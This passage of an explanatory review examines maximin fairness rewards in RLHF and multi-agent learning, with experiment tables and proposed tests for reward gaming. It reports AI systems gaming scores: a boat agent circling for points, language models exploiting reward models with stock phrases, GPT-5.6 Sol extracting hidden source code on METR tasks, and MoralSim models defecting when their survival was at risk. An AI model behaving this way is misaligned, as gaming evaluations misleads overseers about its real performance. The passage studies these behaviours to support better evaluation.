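3. Refit each reward model to the choices of its members, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
4. Find the group with the lowest average reward under the current language model.
5. Adjust the language model to raise that group's reward, minus the penalty, and return to step 4.

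If there are three groups of users but the designer allows for only two, the smallest may be merged into a larger one. The minimum is then taken without a separate score for that group.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method by having GPT-2, a small language model, continue film reviews. Of the simulated users, 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but left them long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them both positive and short. A review can easily be both, so the majority had little to give up.

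The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. GPT-4 played the users, following written descriptions of what each group liked, and the algorithm sorted all the users correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table averages the win rates over three pairs of groups:

| Training | Group A | Group B |
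|---|---|---|
| One reward model, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| One reward model, A outnumbers B 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

When group B was a minority, training with one reward model left it worse off than no training. MaxMin-RLHF raised B's win rate without lowering A's. However, Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the MaxMin model on equal groups, so the fair comparison is with the first row, where B's advantage is 4.3 points. With 50 prompts, one win rate has a standard error of about seven points and an average of three win rates has a standard error of about four, so a 4.3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

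### When the minority is small

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) varied the minority's size. In their film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. They also trained a newer model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on school mathematics problems. For these problems, the majority preferred brief solutions, the minority preferred solutions that reasoned step by step through questions, and both gave some weight to correctness.

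Their own method, SharedRep-RLHF, also maximises the minimum, but its reward models share a layer that learns from everyone's choices. The table shows the minority's average score on the formula that the researchers used to generate its preferences:

| Minority share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
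| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Trained on the true formula | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

The last row shows what maximin training achieves when the groups' rewards are given rather than learned. The shortfall in the other rows comes largely from errors in the reward models. These errors are worst for small groups, which tend to be the ones that most need a maximin reward. If a minority supplies 1% of 10,000 comparisons, its reward model is trained on 100 and the majority's on 9,900. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the minority's is about ten times as large.

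Sharing data helped the smallest minorities in both tasks, but in mathematics separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%. MaxMin-RLHF also did worse in mathematics with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority. Having more minority data can't explain that drop, so differences between training runs probably matter too.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), which looks only at the reward-learning stage, reports that separate reward learning narrowed the gap between groups in a controlled experiment. But bias can remain in the penalty for moving away from the reference model. According to *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the reference model tends to overfit to majority behaviour, so the penalty keeps the policy close to what the majority likes. That study gives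 majority and minority users separate reference models.

### Exploiting the lowest group's reward model

A language model could raise the reward model's score for the lowest-scoring group without satisfying that group any better. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a reward model that looks accurate can allow this. In its example, a reference model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. The true values of these answers are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the reward is 0.6 times the true value plus 0.4 times a spurious score.

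Suppose the spurious score is 1 for the bad answer, perhaps because it contains a phrase that the group's members happened to choose often, and 0 for the others. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(reward/β):

| Policy | Average reward | Average true value | Share of bad answers |
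|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| β = 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 86% |

Training with a strong penalty helps the least satisfied group because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. If the penalty is weak, the reward keeps rising while the true value falls below its starting level.

Real reward models behave similarly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Gao, Schulman and Hilton that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the score given by a stronger one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the divergence between the two scores, but each round helps less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists stock phrases such as "Certainly!" among the symptoms of over-optimisation.

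When a group's score overstates its satisfaction, maximin training harms that group more than training on the sum of the scores would. Suppose the majority's score is 5 and the minority's is 3, and a stock phrase adds 3 to the minority's score without pleasing anyone. Once the model uses the phrase, the minority's score is 6, so training switches to raising the majority's score, although the minority's real satisfaction is still 3. A reward based on the sum would also encourage the phrase, but it would continue to reward real improvements to the minority's answers.

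A reward model error that is harmless in ordinary RLHF can make maximin training favor the wrong policy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that is wrong by a constant still ranks every answer correctly. But suppose two groups' satisfaction is (2,5) under one policy and (4,4) under another, so the second policy has the higher minimum. If the first group's reward model is 4 too high, the measured values are (6,5) and (8,4), and maximin training prefers the first policy. Choosing it over the second raises the measured minimum from 4 to 5 but lowers the true minimum from 4 to 2.

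Comparisons can't reveal this error because they depend only on differences between scores. A designer could set every group's score to zero for the reference model's answers, but the minimum would then measure improvement over that model, so a group it served badly would have no priority over one it served well.

Pessimism of the kind Zhong and colleagues use is a partial defence, since it gives less credit to answers whose reward is uncertain. Mukherjee and colleagues include a similar correction in their algorithm. Pessimism can't prevent an error that the data support, such as a high reward for a phrase that appeared in answers members often chose for some other reason.

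### Checking with people

The direct test of whether training helped the lowest-scoring group is to ask its members to judge new answers from the trained model. Neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Mukherjee and colleagues did this in the experiments above, but they did use GPT-4's verdicts and the formulas behind the simulated preferences as held-out measures. The rise in group B's win rate is some evidence that MaxMin-RLHF did more than inflate a score. But GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so it could have favored the same superficial features both times.

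Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) come closer to a human test in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, though with coffee instead of text. They started with people's ratings of four coffees, trained a policy on one simulated comparison per person, and measured welfare with held-out ratings. For each group, they divided the welfare of the best fixed choice (or random mixture) by the policy's welfare. The worst group's ratio averaged 1.28 under a method that ignored groups and 1.08 under theirs, so that group received roughly 78% and 93% of the benchmark, respectively.

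Their method tries to bring every group close to its own best choice, rather than maximising the minimum. It has information about who is asking, so it can serve different groups differently, which removes much of the conflict that a maximin reward has to settle. The method also protects groups above the minimum, which maximin training can neglect. But its policy only picks among four coffees, so unlike a language model, it can't invent an answer that scores higher than it deserves.

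Human judgements are imperfect too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. Researchers who test a small group should therefore ask its members the same questions more than once.

### Users who exaggerate

Users who know how the training works can cause the same problem as partners that pretend to be poor. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand the rule that combines their answers.

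Suppose one group likes detailed answers and another likes brief ones. If a share p of answers is detailed, the first group's satisfaction is 10p and the second's is 10(1 − p). With honest reports, maximin training settles on p = ½ and each group gets 5. Now the first group claims only half its true satisfaction, 5p. The minimum is highest when 5p = 10(1 − p), which gives p = ⅔:

| | Detailed group | Brief group | Reported minimum | True minimum |
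|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration begins, p = ½ | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| After training, p = ⅔ | 6.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Training raises the minimum satisfaction that the groups report but lowers the true minimum. The language model has done what it was rewarded for, and the group that prefers detailed answers has gamed the reward. If the reward were based on the sum of the groups' satisfaction, the same claim would backfire because the model would give only brief answers. A group would do better to overstate how much it cares.

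Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that people can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF through comparisons alone. In their example, two people, or labellers, value each answer by weighting its two features:

| | Answer a: (½, ½) | Answer b: (¾, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1, true weights (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Labeller 2, true weights (½, ½) | 0.5 | 0.375 |
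| Labeller 1, false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest reports, answer a has the higher minimum. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, the minimum for answer a drops to 0 and the program chooses answer b. Labeller 1 gains 0.25 and labeller 2 loses 0.125. If the program can mix the answers, it gives answer a 43% of the time, and labeller 1 still gets 0.64 instead of 0.5. The proof shows that labellers can have an incentive to lie, but it doesn't show that real users have done so.

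Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, with k labellers, any method under which honesty is always the best strategy can deliver as little as 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction. They propose combining pessimistic estimates with the median of the labellers' weights for each feature. Under some assumptions about the available policies, the gain from lying then shrinks as each labeller supplies more comparisons.

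Their target is average satisfaction, and using the median can leave a minority badly off. Suppose answers range from −1 (brief) to 1 (detailed), and each of three groups has a satisfaction equal to that number times its weight, with weights of 1, 1 and −5. The median weight is 1, so the model gives detailed answers and the third group gets −5. A maximin reward would choose the midpoint, where every group gets 0. The median stays at 1 whether the third group reports its true weight of −5 or exaggerates it to −50, so neither report helps the group.

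## Tests and case reports of gaming by trained agents

Most experiments on fairness rewards report averages over ordinary episodes. An average can hide the few episodes in which one agent ends up with nothing, and it can't show how agents behave in situations that never came up in training. Some researchers have deliberately looked for such failures, but they tested teams of agents and language models trained on other rewards, so their results bear on maximin rewards only indirectly.

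### A search for unfair episodes

Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, built a program that searches for episodes in which a trained team divides its rewards unevenly. It applies Jain's index to the agents' rewards, which gives 1 when all agents earn the same. An episode counts as a failure if the index is at or below a threshold.

The search is a genetic algorithm, but it evolves episodes instead of agents:

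1. Run the trained team many times and record every episode.
2. Keep the most promising episodes. A classifier estimates how likely each one is to be unfair, and a second score measures how close the agents were to choosing different actions.
3. Create variants of these episodes. Mutation goes back to a random step, changes the agents' positions and speeds slightly, and lets the team continue from there. Crossover joins the start of one episode to the end of another at a step where the team was in a similar situation.
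4. Run the mutated episodes, record the failures and repeat from step 3. The crossover episodes run after the search has ended.

The second score matters because a small disturbance can change what an agent does when it is almost indifferent between two actions.

Wang and Xie tested teams of three agents in three tasks. In one, the agents had to spread out over three landmarks. In another, they foraged on an 8 × 8 grid, where one agent was more capable than the other two and some food took several agents to collect. In the third, they chased a single prey. In each task, one team learned by independent Q-learning and another by QMIX, which combines the agents' separate estimates into one estimate for the team. All six teams learned to maximise their total reward, and Wang and Xie describe no fairness reward for any of them.

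The table gives the average number of failures over ten runs of each search:

| Task and learning method | Failure threshold | Random testing | FairTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, independent | 0.80 | 84 | 1,127 |
| Landmarks, QMIX | 0.80 | 96 | 1,055 |
| Foraging, independent | 0.67 | 4,702 | 20,592 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 0.67 | 4,707 | 19,403 |
| Chase, independent | 0.80 | 883 | 4,523 |
| Chase, QMIX | 0.80 | 433 | 1,931 |

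Random testing ran 18,000 episodes each time and found unfair outcomes in about 0.5% of landmark episodes, 2–5% of chases and 26% of foraging episodes. The threshold for unfairness in foraging corresponds to one agent getting nothing while the other two share the reward equally. In a typical chase failure, one predator lags far behind the others.

FairTest searches for failures, so its counts can't be read as failure rates. The counts also exaggerate its advantage over random testing. Both methods nominally had 18,000 episodes, but FairTest ran at least 22,500, because it begins each of its three rounds with 7,500 candidate episodes. In foraging, it found more than 18,000 failures. Its classifier also receives the rewards from each recorded episode, which are enough to calculate Jain's index directly. Some of the advantage therefore probably comes from selecting episodes that had already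 turned out to be unfair. When Wang and Xie left out this selection step in the chase with independent learners, the search found 1,046 failures, not many more than the 908 it found with no guidance.

A low Jain's index also doesn't mean that the worst-off agent did badly. In the chase, each predator's reward is minus its distance from the prey. Totals of (−1, −1, −5) give an index of 0.60, which counts as a failure, while totals of (−50, −50, −50) give a perfect 1, although every predator in the second team did far worse than any in the first. A search for episodes with a low minimum total would flag different ones.

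Wang and Xie suggest retraining teams on the failures but leave this to future work, so there is no evidence yet that it would help. A retrained team might learn to avoid the particular failures it had seen and remain unfair elsewhere. Researchers would need to run a new search on the retrained team to find out. These results also cannot show gaming of a fairness reward, because the teams did not have one.

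### Moral rewards for language models

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used the moral rewards from their earlier work to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model with about two billion parameters, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt showed the payoffs and both players' previous moves, and gave the actions neutral names so that the model could not simply repeat material about the dilemma from its pretraining data. The other player was either a second learning model or a fixed program that copied its partner's last move.

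The model was prompted to score the most points, but the utilitarian and deontological rewards were given for something else. The model learned the moral strategies, and a moral reward could also make it unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. Tennant and colleagues then found that some moral strategies carried over to other two-player games.

An and Du (2026) object in *MoralReason* that the test games were too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned a general principle. This would be a serious problem in a test of maximin training, because in the prisoner's dilemma a model that had only learned to copy its partner would look like a maximin agent. The volunteer's dilemma distinguishes the two, because a maximin agent should cooperate even with a partner that always defects, while a copier would defect.

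An and Du used a collection of 680 written dilemmas instead of games. Each dilemma has two possible actions and was chosen because people disagree about which is right. They rewarded a four-billion-parameter model for its decisions and for reasoning in the style of a particular moral theory. On unseen scenarios, its alignment score rose by 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is better evidence of generalisation than a switch between similar games. But the training and test scenarios came from the same collection, and another language model decided which action each theory recommended for both sets.

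*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) built on both studies. Singh gave some models a moral reward for their moves and others one for their reasoning, which another language model graded. Singh then changed the models' instructions to test whether their moral behaviour would persist. Both rewards made the behaviour steadier, clearly so in the largest model, but not fully reliable. Random rewards brought no such benefit, so additional training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

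Singh also warns that small models may learn moral language rather than moral behaviour. The model's choices serve as the held-out measure. If they stay the same while the grade for its reasoning goes up, the model has gamed the reward. Singh did not check the grades against human judgements, and acknowledges that a larger model could also learn features of style that the grader favours.

### When cooperation is costly

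Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested nine language models without further training. Their benchmark, MoralSim, uses the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which two players pay into a fund that grows and is then divided equally. Each game comes with a story that makes cooperation the moral choice. In one, the head of a technology company can gain customers by training its product on data that violates users' privacy. The other player always cooperated or always defected. In some runs, the simulation ended early if the model's payoff fell too low.

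No model behaved morally throughout. Average morality scores ranged from 7.9% for Qwen-3-235B to 76.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The score is the share of rounds in which the model cooperated or, in the public goods game, the average share of its money it contributed. The moral stories made a difference. With a story, GPT-4o's score rose from 20.1% to 68.1%, but its payoff fell from 79.8% to 32.3% on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%). All nine models scored lower when their survival was at risk. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their ranking is a poor guide to current ones.

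The morality score can't be used as a maximin score. In both games, an agent that maximised the lower of the two payoffs would cooperate with the constant cooperator and defect against the constant defector, provided that both players start each round with the same amount. Its morality score would be only 50%. GPT-4o-mini's 76.3% means that it cooperated more than half the time even with defectors, which made it the worse-off player. Similarly, a model close to elimination may itself be the worst-off, so defecting may increase its maximin reward. But if the minimum includes the users whose privacy is at stake, defecting against a defector may no longer raise it.

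### Agents that gamed a score

Trained agents have gamed other rewards in many cases. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes one of the best known. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for making progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It never finished the race, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

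Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute the boat's behaviour to a shaping reward that was not potential-based. A bonus for every rise in the minimum has the same flaw. They also warn that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one misses. If small Q-learners in a berry world don't game a maximin bonus, that is only limited evidence that more capable agents won't.

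Language models now game much harder tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need to complete software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup.

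The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this requirement did not lead it to change any conclusions.

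Both cases show that capable agents game their scores. Neither involved a group whose worst-off member the agent was supposed to help, so they don't show that agents game maximin rewards. Collections of such cases also can't show how common gaming is, because people write up striking failures but rarely runs in which nothing went wrong. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples by 2020, but nobody knows how many trained agents they came from.

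### A test for a group trained on a maximin reward

A direct test would take a group trained with a maximin bonus and change one thing at a time. Take the earlier example, in which training raises the lowest score (health plus berries carried) from 3 to 6 and the hungriest agent used to eat two berries per episode. In the simplest cases, a group that protects its hungriest member and a group that games the score would differ as follows:

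| Condition | Protects the hungriest | Games the score |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus in place | Hungriest agent eats 5 | Hungriest agent eats 2 |
| New group, carried berries don't count | Still eats about 5 | May eat more than 2 |
| Same group, scarcer food, no more learning | Eats more than in a group without the bonus | Eats no more than in a group without the bonus |
| Same group, no bonus, learning continues | Score and meals both fall | Only the score falls |

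Among the experiments with maximin bonuses, *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* comes closest to using a held-out measure, the test in the first row, because it reports berries eaten as well as well-being. Chakraborty et al. and Mukherjee et al. ran a similar check on language models, using simulated users.

Other tests could borrow the design of *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 98 small worlds based on the trolley problem. In these worlds an agent can, for example, divert a trolley from five people towards three. The ordinary reward is for reaching a goal quickly and unharmed, and a separate program scores how well the agent follows a ranked list of moral norms. The software can also turn those norms into a training penalty, but the moral score is then no longer a held-out measure.

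Researchers should also decide in advance how to treat episodes in which they detect gaming, because the choice can change the results substantially, as it did in METR's estimates. Reporting the result under each treatment, as METR did, lets readers judge for themselves.

To test for gaming, researchers could train new groups of agents under slightly different counting rules. One formula could leave out carried berries, and another could count dead agents as zero in the minimum, so that a death no longer raises the survivors' reward. If the hungriest agent eats about the same amount under every formula, the original group probably didn't depend on these loopholes. If it eats much more once carried berries stop counting, the original formula was encouraging agents to stockpile food instead of feeding each other.

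The published accounts of the two Bristol experiments don't include this comparison. Demir and colleagues did something similar with other fairness rewards by comparing each agent with its own range, but tested this together with two other changes.

**Unfamiliar scarcity.** Researchers would stop training the agents, then either reduce the food supply or slow one agent down. The remaining food must still be enough for every agent to survive. If each of four agents needs five berries, a supply of 20 is a demanding test because all four survive only if they share equally. With 16 berries, at least one agent must starve, so researchers can't use the survival of the worst-off to tell a protective group from a selfish one.

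MoralSim's survival runs are the closest published test, although its models had no maximin training and faced a threat to themselves rather than to a poorer neighbour. FairTest disturbs the positions and speeds of trained agents but not their supplies. Researchers could adapt its search by replacing Jain's index with the gap between the rewarded minimum and the held-out minimum, and by letting mutation remove berries as well as move agents. The search would then look for episodes in which an agent goes hungry despite a high score.

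**Removal of the bonus.** The agents have to keep learning after the bonus is removed, because a fixed policy doesn't respond to changes in its reward. If the lowest score and the hungriest agent's meals both fall, the agents had been protecting that agent, but only while they received the bonus. If the score falls and the meals don't, the bonus had raised the score without getting that agent more food. If neither falls, sharing may have become worthwhile without the bonus, for example because agents that hoard no longer receive food from others. A second group should keep the bonus and train for the same extra time, because behaviour may change with further training anyway.

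Chelărescu's lever game is a small precedent, since one agent kept working after the other had stopped rewarding it. Tennant and colleagues switched from a selfish reward to a moral one halfway through training. Reversing that order, with a maximin bonus first and a selfish reward second, would show how long the worst-off keep their gains once agents are no longer rewarded for helping them.
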